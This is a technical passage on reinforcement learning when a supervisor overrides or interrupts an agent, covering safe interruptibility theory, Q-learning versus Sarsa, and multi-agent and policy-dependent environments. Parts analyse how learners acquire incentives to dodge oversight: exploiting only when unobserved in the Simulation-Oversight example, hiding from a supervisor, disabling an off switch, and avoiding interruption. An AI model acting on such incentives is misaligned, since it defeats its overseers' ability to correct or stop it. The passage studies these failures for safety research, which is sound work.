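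The toy car from the first section has the same problem if its safety driver always corrects at the edge. The car never experiences the penalty of 10 for holding its course there. If the entry for holding at the edge starts at 0, the car learns to correct, because correcting has a value of 2. If the entry starts above 2, the car keeps proposing to hold, and it leaves the road as soon as the driver is gone. The theorems would rule this out only if the driver, whose job is to keep the car on the road, sometimes let it leave the road during training.

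*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) trained tabular Q-learning on FrozenLake, a small grid game with holes in the ice, using a behaviour policy that never entered unsafe states. The values of unsafe state-action pairs stayed at 0. Under the game's standard rewards, a fall ends the episode with a reward of 0, so these values would happen to be correct. Even so, ordinary Q-learning overestimated values near the holes. Ordinary Q-learning and the paper's modified version both learned policies that succeeded more often than the behaviour policy, but the modified version learned faster and more steadily.

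### Neural networks and actions that never happen

A table at least keeps the value of an unseen action at its initial setting. In a neural network, updates for other actions can change that value too. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, when learning from a fixed dataset, the maximum in the Q-learning target can select an action that the data never contain in the next state. If the network overestimates that action, the error enters the target and spreads to the states that lead to that next state. An action that a supervisor always blocks is also missing from the data.

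*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) measures how far such errors can pull the preferred action away from the data. The researchers trained networks on recorded behaviour from simulated robots, using a Sarsa-type rule that evaluates only recorded actions, and then searched for the action each network valued most highly. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible action, the recorded actions in four datasets averaged between 0.62 and 0.84, while the highest-valued actions averaged between 0.95 and 0.99. Layer normalisation, a common way to stabilise a network, barely changed this.

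The paper attributes the result to a common type of network whose output tends to continue in a straight line beyond its training data. If the estimated value is rising at the edge of the data, it keeps rising beyond that edge. If a car's driver never allows sharp turns, such a network could rate the sharpest turn highest because gentle turns in that direction had gone well.

The problem also occurs when an agent keeps collecting new data. Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, used TD3, an algorithm for continuous actions, to train a simulated dog to walk. Like virtual Sarsa, TD3 computes its target from the action its current policy would take in the next state, whether or not that action is in the data. They tested the value network on a held-out 5% of the agent's experience. They also reset the simulator to those same states and executed the current policy's actions instead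 of the recorded ones. The network's errors were larger for the current policy's actions, the kind TD3 uses in every target, than for the recorded ones. Overestimation grew when they raised the number of updates per new observation from 1 to 8 and 16.

The dog's errors did not grow without limit, because the agent kept collecting new data. An agent that overestimates an action will normally try it and discover the error, but if the action is permanently blocked, the agent can only propose it again. Voelcker and colleagues' mathematical analysis points to the same difficulty. For values computed as weighted sums of fixed features, they show that their guarantee of stable learning depends on the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policies that produced the data. This difference is zero when the current policy produces all the data. In a MAMDP, the empirical policy produces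 the data while virtual Sarsa evaluates the virtual policy, so the difference can remain however long training lasts.

One remedy is to leave blocked actions out of the maximum. *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines* (2025) does this for a deep version of Q-learning that schedules factory work. The program sets the value of every infeasible action to minus infinity, both before the agent chooses an action and when computing the update. In the task with one state, this would give the allowed action its correct value of 10, whatever the initial value of the blocked one. However, this method requires knowing in advance which actions the environment will block.

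Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, propose a different remedy for agents with a shield, a filter that replaces unsafe actions. They warn that if a shield wrongly lets unsafe actions through early in training, the agent may get stuck proposing them because of their high rewards. After an override, their algorithm therefore moves the value of the rejected action towards 0 and updates the value of the executed action as usual. They prove that the table converges to the best values achievable within the shield's restrictions, provided that rewards are never negative and the shield's estimates of what is safe also converge. Because rewards are never negative, 0 is the lowest possible return, so a rejected action cannot look better than a permitted one.

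Lim and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth average that gives little weight to actions the safe behaviour policy rarely takes. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they compared the learned values with the returns the agents obtained. Their method's values closely matched the returns in four of six settings. In the other two, where the actions were continuous and they had to estimate the behaviour policy from a dataset, the values did not match.

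All three remedies stop the agent from relying on values it has no evidence for, but they do so by building the restriction into what it learns. If a blocked action is the best choice in the underlying MDP, an agent trained with any of them would usually still avoid that action after the block is removed.

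## What did the earlier theory of interruptible agents prove?

An agent cannot learn the true value of an action that its overseer always blocks. Five years before the MAMDP was introduced, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) solved the same problem by letting the block occasionally fail. It proved that, under this condition, Q-learning learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

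The theory's first example is a warehouse robot that receives 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for fetching a box to 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors. The designer's reward function was correct, but the interventions changed the task the robot was learning.

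### Interruption as an imposed policy

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy. The learner then records the return indoors as something it did, and not as something that happens to robots that go outside. Their interruption scheme has three parts:

- The initiation function I(h) gives the probability that an interruption should start after the history h of actions and observations. It might be 1 when the operator has sent a stop signal or the robot is close to a cliff.
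- The interruption policy π_INT selects the actions during an interruption, such as stepping back from the cliff.
- The number θ, between 0 and 1, scales the probability that the interruption takes effect. It may change over time.

Together they turn the agent's base policy π into an interruptible policy:

INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θ I(h) π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ I(h)) π(a | h)

θ is not the probability that somebody presses the stop button. It is the probability that the agent switches to the interruption policy once somebody has pressed it, and the designer sets it as part of the agent. If θ were 1 in a state where the operator always presses the button, the agent could never try anything else there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore keep θ below 1 while the agent learns and let it approach 1 in the limit.

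### The definition

The definition of safe interruptibility starts from a history that the interruptible policy has produced up to time t. It compares the expected returns of the agent's base policy and the optimal policy from then on, without further interruptions. The base policy is strongly safely interruptible if, for every initiation function and every interruption policy, some sequence of θ approaching 1 makes the gap between these returns go to 0 with probability 1. It is weakly safely interruptible if the same holds for the gap's average over time.

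This can conflict with maximizing reward during training. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with two states and a discount factor of γ = 0.5. In the first state, action a gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to the second state, while b gives 0.9 and keeps the agent in the first. In the second state, a would again give 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which gives 0.

| Behaviour, starting in the first state | Return without interruptions | Return when θ is at least 0.5 |
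|---|---|---|
| Always a | 2 | at most 1.75 |
| Always b | 1.8 | 1.8 |

With frequent interruptions, the best policy is to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts. This policy remains 0.2 below the optimum for the uninterrupted task no matter how long training lasts, so it fails even the weak version.

### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

The results for learning algorithms make the same assumptions about states, actions, rewards and learning rates as the MAMDP theorems, and also require every state to be reachable from every other. The two positive results also require the base policy to become greedy in the limit, the interruptible policy to provide coverage, and θ to approach 1.

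| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Safely interruptible? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the one with the highest value | yes, in the strong sense (Theorem 14) |
| Sarsa | the one executed | no, not even in the weak sense (Theorem 15) |
| Safe Sarsa | one sampled from the base policy | yes, in the strong sense (Theorem 17) |

Q-learning passes because its target contains no interruptions, as in the proof for MAMDPs. Sarsa's target includes forced actions, so in the two-state example it learns to stay in the first state. Safe Sarsa changes only where a′ comes from:

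Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ], where a′ is sampled from π(· | s′)

This is also the update of virtual Sarsa. If P_A is the interruption formula above, the two algorithms are the same. The theorems differ in how they obtain coverage. Langlois and Everitt have to assume it, because P_A can be anything. Orseau and Armstrong can guarantee it, because the designer controls θ. One of their schedules uses n, the number of visits to a state so far, and constants c and c′ between 0 and 1:

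ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n

The probability of taking an exploratory action and not being interrupted is then proportional to 1/n, and the sum of 1/n is infinite. If both constants equal 1 and the toy car's driver always wants to correct at the edge, the correction would fail to take effect about 2,000 times in a million visits to the edge. In those million visits, a car that already prefers to correct would hold its course and leave the road about 7 times. Each tenfold increase in visits would add only about one more such accident, which is enough for the proof but makes learning very slow.

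The other schedule, ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t, needs no count for each state, but θ rises much more slowly. With c′ = 1, the agent still disregards 7% of interruptions after a million steps, and it would need about 10⁴³ steps to get down to 1%. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable from the start but slows exploration even further.

*Enter the Matrix* (2017) objects that the method blocks learning about lost reward only if the new parameter θ changes slowly enough. However, the speed matters only for making sure that enough actions get tried. θ could rise faster if the overseer steps in rarely or the interruption policy itself tries many actions. Orseau and Armstrong leave open how much faster in general.

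In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund (2018) objects to two further assumptions: that the agent always perceives its state correctly, and that the overseer can interrupt it in any state. In the paper's example, a corrupted sensor makes one state look like another. An agent in the first state that takes the greedy action for the second loses 30 units of reward. Nobody can interrupt it there, so a fully greedy agent repeats the mistake forever. Some permanent randomness would let it escape, but the theorems require the randomness to disappear.

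### Agents that learn from whole histories

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a result for ideal agents in any computable deterministic environment, even if no simple state summarises the past. They modify an agent by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, because Hutter's AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, doesn't explore enough to qualify. Lattimore and Hutter's agent goes through a list of all such environments, acts optimally for the first one consistent with its history, and occasionally explores at random. If a false model keeps reducing the agent's reward, it makes a wrong prediction within a bounded number of steps under a suitable policy, so a long enough run of uninterrupted exploration can expose it. The modified agent explores more often than the original and is safely interruptible in the weak sense for θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). The original exploration rate would have required θ = 1 − 1/log(log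 t), which still disregards 38% of interruptions after a million steps. No computer could run either version, so the theorem shows only that very general learning ability does not by itself rule out safe interruptibility.

### What the MAMDP adds and leaves out

In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the decision to interrupt depends on the history, not on the policy. The MAMDP adds supervisors who respond to the policy, like the one in Simulation-Oversight. Langlois and Everitt also use it to study black-box policy search, because Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether such algorithms are safely interruptible.

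The MAMDP, however, has a finite set of states that the agent fully observes, so it has no counterpart to the theorem about history-based agents. Its P_A is also fixed over time, whereas θ changes. This difference doesn't affect what Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to, but it could matter for algorithms that respond to interruptions.

### Several agents

The guarantee for a single agent does not carry over to a group. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car can therefore learn to tailgate, because both cars then go faster. Nobody interrupts Bob's car, but Q-learning treats Adam's braking as part of that car's environment and so learns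 from it.

A small game from their paper shows the distortion in numbers. Agents A and B each choose 0 or 1, and both receive 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. Interruptions force B to play 1. Suppose B prefers 0 and explores with ε = 0.1:

| Probability that an interruption forces B's action | A's average reward for playing 0 | A's average reward for playing 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
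| 0.9 | 0.095 | 0.905 |

If A records only its own actions, B's interruptions reverse its preference.

The original definition is hard to apply to several agents, because each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, and learning in groups often isn't guaranteed to converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead define dynamic safe interruptibility by two conditions. First, the agents still execute every joint action in every state infinitely often for some sequence of θ that approaches 1. Second, the probability of each possible next table does not depend on θ, given the current tables, state and action.

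Q-learning meets both conditions if each agent observes everyone's actions and keeps a value for each combination of actions. In the game, the combination (0, 0) always gives a reward of 1, no matter why B played 0. But with ten agents and two actions each, every agent needs to store 1,024 values per state.

Agents that see only their own actions can correct for this by discarding every step in which any agent was subject to an interruption. B plays 0 in 95% of the remaining steps, so A's average rewards return to those in the first row of the table. This requires every agent to receive a signal indicating whether an interruption has occurred anywhere in the group.

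The reason for an interruption matters too. If an overseer flagged only the steps that ended in a certain state, discarding them would make that state look unreachable. El Mhamdi and colleagues' model excludes such interruptions because each agent reads its stop button before choosing an action. For the same reason, it excludes safety filters that react to proposed actions. If a filter overrode B only when B proposed 0, the remaining data would contain no step in which B played 0, and A would learn that playing 0 is never rewarded.

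The paper's first exploration schedule needs a correction. As printed, it sets ε and 1 − θ for m agents to constants divided by the m-th root of n. The lower bound in the proof multiplies εᵐ by (1 − θ)ᵐ, which gives a multiple of 1/n² instead of the 1/n that the proof claims, and the sum of 1/n² is finite. Using the 2m-th root repairs the argument and reproduces Orseau and Armstrong's schedule for one agent. With two agents and constants of 1, each agent would then still disregard 10% of interruptions after 10,000 visits to a state. The paper's logarithmic schedule does not need this correction.

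In a published review, a NeurIPS (2017) reviewer objected that the paper considers only tabular learning, so its analysis seems to break down when there are infinitely many states, and called the discarding of data "overly strong". El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network may overfit the states that interruptions push the agents into. They suggest, but did not test, training the network more often on experience from long after the last interruption.

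Dynamic safe interruptibility does not imply the original property, because an agent that explores but never updates its Q-table satisfies both conditions of the dynamic definition without learning anything.

### Work since 2025

Recent work has extended the theory to the agent's goals and memory. When Orseau and Armstrong's paper appeared, MIRI, a research institute Armstrong was affiliated with, described interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, the broader property of an agent that helps its operators correct or replace it. Safe interruptibility concerns temporary changes to the agent's policy, but operators may also want to change its goal.

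Hudson (2025) notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* that Orseau and Armstrong's approach requires a state space that contains neither the agent nor the shutdown signal. The restriction matters because, if shutdown is a transition to another state, Q-learning learns how much shutdown reduces reward, as it does for any other transition. Hudson therefore defines interruptibility as a property of goals. A goal is corrigible if the prospect of an update through an approved channel never changes which actions are optimal. A corrigible goal is also interruptible if the possibility that such an update cuts an action short never changes which actions are optimal.

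His construction lets the agent refuse updates without penalty. The reward for each action is the value that action would have under the original goal if the agent refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent maximises only this immediate reward. Like Q-learning in a MAMDP, it evaluates its actions as if no intervention would follow, but the bonus also gives it a reason to accept one.

Conrad and colleagues study what happens when an interruption ends. They add a fourth component to Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, the probability that the supervisor hands back control after a given number of steps. Their simulated drone uses a recurrent network, whose memory keeps updating while the supervisor steers. They compared flights with and without interruptions, using the same starting conditions and random seeds. In 15% of the pairs, the drone collided after regaining control in the interrupted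 flight but did not collide in the uninterrupted one. This fell to between 4% and 6% for networks that also received a signal indicating whether the supervisor had replaced the last action.

One long interruption did more harm than several short ones. In 48% of pairs, a drone interrupted once for 20 steps failed a mission that its counterpart completed, compared with about 30% for four interruptions of 5 steps. The simulation is two-dimensional and simplified, but it shows a risk that the theorems for fully observed MDPs don't cover. In those MDPs, the current state contains everything the agent needs, so a policy that is optimal in every state can resume from wherever an interruption leaves the agent.

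Elsewhere, "interruptibility" now often refers to a control mechanism. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using mechanisms that are outside the agent's reasoning and that it cannot tamper with. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong for a similar requirement and adds that overseers must be able to stop tasks an agent has delegated to others. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), an "interruptible" web agent is one that adapts when a user changes a request midway. An agent could meet any of these requirements and still learn to avoid situations in which people interrupt it.

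## What does Sarsa learn when it sees the overridden actions?

Virtual Sarsa ignores a supervisor because it draws the next action in its update from the agent's own policy. Ordinary Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call empirical Sarsa when it runs on a MAMDP, uses the next action that the environment executes. In the earlier episode of Simulation-Oversight, the agent moves from Choice to Real, proposes Exploit and has to abort. The Q-learning target for choosing Real was 3, the value of Exploit, but the empirical Sarsa target is −3, the value of Abort, so the agent learns a low value for going to Real.

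### The empirical policy value equations

Empirical Sarsa aims at a table and a policy that together satisfy two conditions, which Langlois and Everitt call the empirical policy value objective:

Q^emp_π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P_S(s′ | s, a) Σ_a′ P_A(a′ | π, s′) Q^emp_π(s′, a′)

π(s) = argmax_a Q^emp_π(s, a)

For a fixed policy π, P_A(a′ | π, s′) is by definition the empirical policy π̇(a′ | s′), so the first equation is the ordinary Bellman equation for π̇. Q^emp_π in Proposition 4 is therefore the action-value function of π̇ in the underlying MDP. Every policy has exactly one such table, and each entry is the correct expected return if the environment executes a in s and the overrides then continue as usual.

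The greedy condition treats the current step differently from all later ones. For the current step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the environment executed it, even when the environment is certain to execute something else. In Real, an empirical Sarsa agent therefore keeps proposing Exploit no matter how often the supervisor stops it, just as a Q-learning agent does. But in Choice, the forced aborts lower the value of going to Real.

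Langlois and Everitt describe this behaviour with two kinds of incentive. An adversarial state incentive encourages the agent to steer towards states where overrides do less harm, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch beforehand. An adversarial policy incentive encourages it to choose its current action, or its policy, so as not to trigger the override. They conclude from a causal diagram that the empirical policy value objective creates only the adversarial state incentive. The diagram shows one decision and holds the policy for all later steps fixed. They could not draw the complete objective as a single decision problem because the values the agent maximises change with its policy.

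A helpful override can also change what empirical Sarsa learns. In the toy car with a penalty of 100 for leaving the road, Sarsa with ε = 0.1 stayed in the middle of the lane because a random slip at the edge carried such a large penalty. If a driver always corrects at the edge, the slip never happens. The values in the middle become about 3.98 for holding and 2.97 for correcting, so the car drifts to the edge again. That choice is right only while the driver is there, because without the driver, a car that keeps exploring will incur the penalty of 100 on 5% of its visits to the edge.

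### Exploration noise and the cliff

Sarsa's caution in Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task is the best-known example of the same effect. If exploration counts as an action modification, the virtual policy is greedy and ordinary Sarsa is empirical Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa would use the greedy policy's next action in its update, which would make it identical to Q-learning.

The shortest path in that task goes through ten squares next to the cliff. With four possible moves and ε = 0.1, the agent has a 2.5% chance of stepping over the edge at each square, or about 22% per crossing. Empirical Sarsa includes these falls in the values of the moves that lead to the edge, so it takes the longer path.

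*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a smaller example with three states, two actions, l and r, and γ = 0.9. Without exploration, r is the better action in state y, with a value of 75.8 against 74.9 for l. If the agent explores half the time, it will sometimes take a bad action in a neighbouring state, and l becomes the better choice in y, with a value of 58.8 against 58.6 for r.

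On the cliff, empirical Sarsa also picks each move as if that move could not slip. This does no harm, because uniform noise affects every proposal equally. If the agent proposes b, its expected return is (1 − ε) times the value of b plus ε times the average value of all actions. The second term is the same for every b, so the action with the highest value is still the best proposal. An override that depends on the proposal can change which proposal is best. In Real, for example, a supervisor might block Exploit and allow Complete, and empirical Sarsa would still propose Exploit.

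Singh and colleagues study Sarsa with exploration rules that give each action a fixed probability according to its rank in the table. An ε-greedy rule is one example, because it gives one probability to the top action and another to each of the rest. They prove that, under the usual conditions on coverage and learning rates, Sarsa converges to a unique table, and its policy is the best among all policies that have to explore in this way.

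The proof extends the contraction argument for Q-learning from the highest value in a state to the value at every other rank, and so to any average of these values with fixed weights. It requires each weight to be attached to a rank, and it fails if an override can shift the weights abruptly after a slight change in the table.

### Policy iteration that makes things worse

Policy iteration also has an empirical version. It computes Q^emp for the current policy, makes the policy greedy with respect to it, and repeats. In an ordinary MDP, no such step can lower the return. The following run in Simulation-Oversight starts from the honest policy, which chooses Real and completes the task everywhere:

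| Policy in Choice | Policy in Sim | Policy in Real | Value of choosing Real | Value of choosing Sim | Return of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Complete | Complete | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 0.6 | −2.6 |
| Sim | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Executing Exploit would bring 1 more than Complete in both Sim and Real, so the greedy step switches to Exploit in both. Without the supervisor, this would raise the return from 1.8 to 2.8. But the switch in Sim makes the supervisor abort every visit to Real, and the return falls to −2.6.

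The new table includes the forced aborts. Choosing Real is now worth −2.6, and choosing Sim is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6, so the next greedy step switches to Sim. Another round changes nothing, and the procedure stops at a return of 0.6, a third of its starting return.

The policy improvement theorem fails here because it assumes that changing the policy in one state leaves behaviour in all other states unchanged. This holds for the virtual policy but not for the empirical one, since the change in Sim altered what the environment executes in Real. The procedure also never returns to the honest policy, because the entries for Sim omit the effect on Real, as in Q-learning.

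Choosing Sim and exploiting everywhere is the only solution of the two equations in this environment, and the trained Sarsa agents learned this policy. Their constant exploration rate of 0.1 changes the values in Choice to about −2.27 for Real and 0.49 for Sim, so they still prefer Sim.

### A task with no solution

Langlois and Everitt's appendix contains a task in which no policy satisfies both equations. It has one state, three actions and γ = 0.9:

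| Action | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | the episode ends |
| 2 | −2 | the episode ends |
| 3 | 1 | the agent stays in the same state |

The environment overrides the agent only if its policy proposes action 3 with probability exactly 1, in which case it executes action 2 instead.

Action 1 always has a value of 2 and action 2 a value of −2, so a greedy policy never proposes action 2. Let α be the probability of action 3, with the rest on action 1. If α is below 1, nothing is overridden, and the value of action 3 satisfies

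Q(3) = 1 + 0.9 [ 2(1 − α) + α Q(3) ]

which gives

Q(3) = 2 + 0.8 / (1 − 0.9α)

This is always more than 2, so a greedy policy would always propose action 3. But if α = 1, the environment executes action 2 on the next step, and Q(3) drops to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8, so a greedy policy would propose action 1. Neither case is consistent, so the equations have no solution.

The paper contains two slips that do not affect its conclusion. Its printed formula for Q(3), 1/(1 − α) + 1.8, is correct only for α = 0. For α = 1, the paper names action 2 as the greedy choice, although action 1 has a higher value.

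Empirical policy iteration never converges in this task. If the policy always proposes action 1, action 3 looks better, with a value of 2.8 against 2 for action 1. If the policy always proposes action 3, action 1 looks better, at 2 against −0.8. The procedure therefore alternates between the two policies, whose returns are 2 and −2 respectively.

Both are far below what the agent could earn. A policy that proposes action 3 with probability 0.99 and action 1 otherwise has an expected return of about 9.27. The return approaches 10 as α approaches 1 but drops to −2 at α = 1, so the task has no optimal policy either.

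### The gap in the convergence theorem

When the equations do have a solution, empirical Sarsa converges to the values in that solution with probability 1, provided the policy becomes greedy in the limit and coverage holds (Theorem 8). This result relies on Theorem 5, which covers any Sarsa-type update whose next action comes from a rule Λ. The rule can depend on the whole table, and for empirical Sarsa it includes P_A. By Theorem 5, if some table Q^Λ is consistent with the rule, then it is the only such table and learning converges to it.

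The proof of Theorem 5 contains an error. It has to show that the average target is closer to Q^Λ than the current table Q is. For a given next state s′, the relevant difference is

Σ_a Λ(a | s′, Q) Q(s′, a) − Σ_a Λ(a | s′, Q^Λ) Q^Λ(s′, a)

The printed proof replaces it with

Σ_a Λ(a | s′, Q) [ Q(s′, a) − Q^Λ(s′, a) ]

The replacement weights both tables by Q's action probabilities. When both tables have the same weights, the difference cannot exceed the largest gap between them, and multiplying by γ gives a contraction. But the original expression weights each table differently, so the difference can be much larger if a small change in a table greatly changes the probabilities Λ assigns. For a greedy rule, both sums are maxima, so the bound is correct even though the step is not. This is why Theorems 6 and 7, on Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, still hold.

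For empirical Sarsa, the conclusion itself can fail. The following counterexample does not come from the paper. An agent starts in a state where it can choose L or R, for a reward of 0. L leads to a state called Left and R to a state called Right. Each has a good action worth 1 and a bad action worth −1, and the episode ends after either. The overseer looks at the agent's policy in the starting state. In the branch that the policy favours, it has the good action executed, and in the other branch the bad one, whatever the agent proposes there. With γ = 0.9, the values in the starting state are:

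| Policy in the starting state | Value of L | Value of R |
|---|---|---|
| Always L | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Always R | −0.9 | 0.9 |

In both rows the policy picks the action with the higher value. The good action also has the higher value in Left and in Right, so an agent that proposes it there is greedy everywhere. Both policies therefore solve the equations, so the solution is not unique, contrary to Theorem 5. The two tables differ by 1.8. If the operator were a contraction with γ = 0.9, applying it would bring them to within 1.62 of each other, but it leaves both unchanged.

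In this form, the example lacks the coverage that Theorem 8 requires, because an agent that has settled on L never experiences the good action in Right. We can fix this by adding noise, so that the overseer's chosen action happens 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. The values become 0.72 and −0.72, and an exploring agent now experiences everything infinitely often. The conditions of Theorem 8 then hold, but both policies still solve the equations, so there is no single solution for the table to converge to.

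Which solution a learner reaches depends on chance and on details of the program. If the table starts at 0 and the program breaks ties by a fixed order, as Langlois and Everitt's does, the agent will usually settle on the action that comes first in that order, which can be the worse one. For example, if the good action in Right were worth only 0.5, always choosing R would still solve the equations of the version without noise, but it would earn half the return of always choosing L.

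Theorem 8 has a second weakness. Its proof assumes that, as exploration shrinks, the executed actions approach those of a fully greedy policy, which can fail if P_A is discontinuous. Suppose the task from the appendix is changed so that a policy that always proposes action 3 gets action 1 executed instead of action 2. The equations now have exactly one solution, which is to always propose action 3, with a value of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. But a learner whose ε shrinks without reaching 0 never triggers the override, so it keeps repeating action 3, whose value approaches 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If ε shrinks slowly enough to ensure coverage, all the theorem's conditions hold, yet the learner converges to 10 instead of 2.8.

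Sarsa does converge to a unique table under many ordinary overrides. Suppose a driver takes over in certain states with a fixed probability and then follows a fixed rule, regardless of the car's policy. The average value of the next action is then a fixed mixture of the highest value and an average with fixed weights, so Singh and colleagues' argument applies. Their argument does not cover Simulation-Oversight, but Sarsa converges there too. The entries in Sim and Real depend only on immediate rewards, so they settle first. This fixes the policy in Sim, which fixes the supervisor's behaviour, and the entries in Choice then settle.

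A weaker version of Theorem 8 is also true in general. Suppose that P_A changes smoothly with the action probabilities, coverage holds, and the agent's policy converges. Empirical Sarsa is then, in effect, evaluating a fixed policy, so its table converges to the correct values for the limiting policy. Since the agent becomes greedy in the limit, that policy must solve both equations. This does not show whether the policy converges or, if it does, to which solution.

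### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues prove a result of this weaker kind for Newcomblike environments, where rewards and transitions may depend on the agent's policy. They call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it uses has the highest expected return, given that the agent has this policy. The term comes from a doctrine in philosophical decision theory that a decision is rational only if the acts it selects are best given that decision.

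Their Theorem 2 concerns learners that estimate action values and become greedy in the limit. If such a learner's policy converges and its value estimates are then correct for that policy, the policy must be strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. Otherwise, another action would eventually have a higher estimated value, and the learner would switch to it.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, although always taking one box earns twice as much. The honest policy in Simulation-Oversight is not ratifiable either, because exploiting would be better in both Sim and Real for an agent that has this policy. The empirical policy value equations impose the same kind of condition as strong ratifiability, but on executed actions.

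Bell and colleagues' result also applies to Q-learning, which ignores overrides in a MAMDP. The reward for an executed action in a MAMDP is the same whatever the policy, but in a Newcomblike environment the reward for a recorded action can depend on the policy, so the values Q-learning estimates from the data can too.

If the learner doesn't explore forever, the actions that its policy uses must still all be equally good, but an action that it never uses may be better. Every deterministic policy meets this weaker condition, including always taking one box. An agent that stops exploring early can therefore settle on a policy that happens to be better than the one it would reach if it kept exploring.

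Bell and colleagues prove that at least one ratifiable policy exists if rewards and transitions are continuous in the policy, meaning that a small change in the action probabilities has only a small effect on them. Their proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, and the same reasoning works for the empirical policy value equations if P_A is continuous.

In the task from the appendix, the override depends on whether the probability of action 3 is exactly 1. Suppose instead that the environment replaces two thirds of all proposals of action 3 with action 2. The equations then have a solution, in which the agent proposes action 3 a third of the time and action 1 otherwise. The expected value on the next step is 10/9, so action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10/9 = 2, the same as action 1.

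But an ε-greedy agent cannot learn this policy, because it always gives most of the probability to a single action. Bell and colleagues make the same point with Death in Damascus, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who has predicted his policy, is waiting in one of the two cities. If the man receives 10 for escaping and 0 for dying, the only ratifiable policy, which is also the optimal one, is to choose each city half the time. An ε-greedy agent that explores forever cannot converge to it.

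A softmax agent, which chooses higher-valued actions more often and gradually becomes greedier, does better in some of these cases. In a variant where dying in Aleppo is worth 5, the ratifiable policy is to go there two thirds of the time, and softmax agents reliably learned it if they became greedy slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which such an agent almost surely never converges. In a third test, agents played rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chose each action with the same probability as they did, and the penalty for losing was 10 times the reward for winning. The ε-greedy agents kept switching between actions, and each cycle took longer than the one before. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither softmax nor ε-greedy agents converge in this game.

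Continuity does not make the solution unique either. In the Coordination Game, the agent plays against a copy of its own policy, and both players receive 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all ratifiable. A learner that initially favours b can therefore settle on always choosing b and receive only half the possible reward, as in the example with L and R.

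The distinction between a stable policy and an optimal one also arises in performative reinforcement learning, where rewards and transitions respond to the policy that a designer deploys. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022) repeatedly optimise the policy for the environment that the previous policy produced, which resembles empirical policy iteration. The process converges to a performatively stable policy, one that retraining would leave unchanged, given an extra regularisation term in the objective and assumptions about how the transitions respond. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such policies are suboptimal and that earlier extensions of the method all targeted them. Its goal is an algorithm that converges to the optimal policy instead.

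An agent can reach the optimal policy by assigning values to whole policies. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that compares a list of candidate policies by their expected reward in the worst case it considers possible. They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor, where one box always contains 1 and the other contains 10 only if the predictor expects the agent to take just that box. Taking just the second box is optimal if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent chose the optimal policy at every accuracy they tried. However, the agent knew the rewards and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn.

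## What do black-box policy search and policy gradients learn?

Like the agent that Aryal and colleagues built, black-box policy search compares whole policies, but it estimates how good each one is by running it. Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms do this using only the policy and total reward from each trial.

Overrides happen during the trial, so the total reward already includes their effects. Langlois and Everitt prove (Proposition 1) that a policy satisfies the reward maximisation objective on a MAMDP if and only if it is an optimal policy for that MAMDP. This follows directly from the definition of an optimal policy as one that maximises the expected return with overrides in place. The objective contains no Bellman equation, so it doesn't require choosing which next action to use.

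However, black-box search learns slowly because it gets only one noisy score per episode, with no information about which actions produced it. Q-learning can improve its table after every step.

### The best policy in Simulation-Oversight

In Simulation-Oversight, the supervisor forces an abort in Real with probability e, the probability that the policy exploits in Sim. These are the returns of all the deterministic policies that never abort voluntarily:

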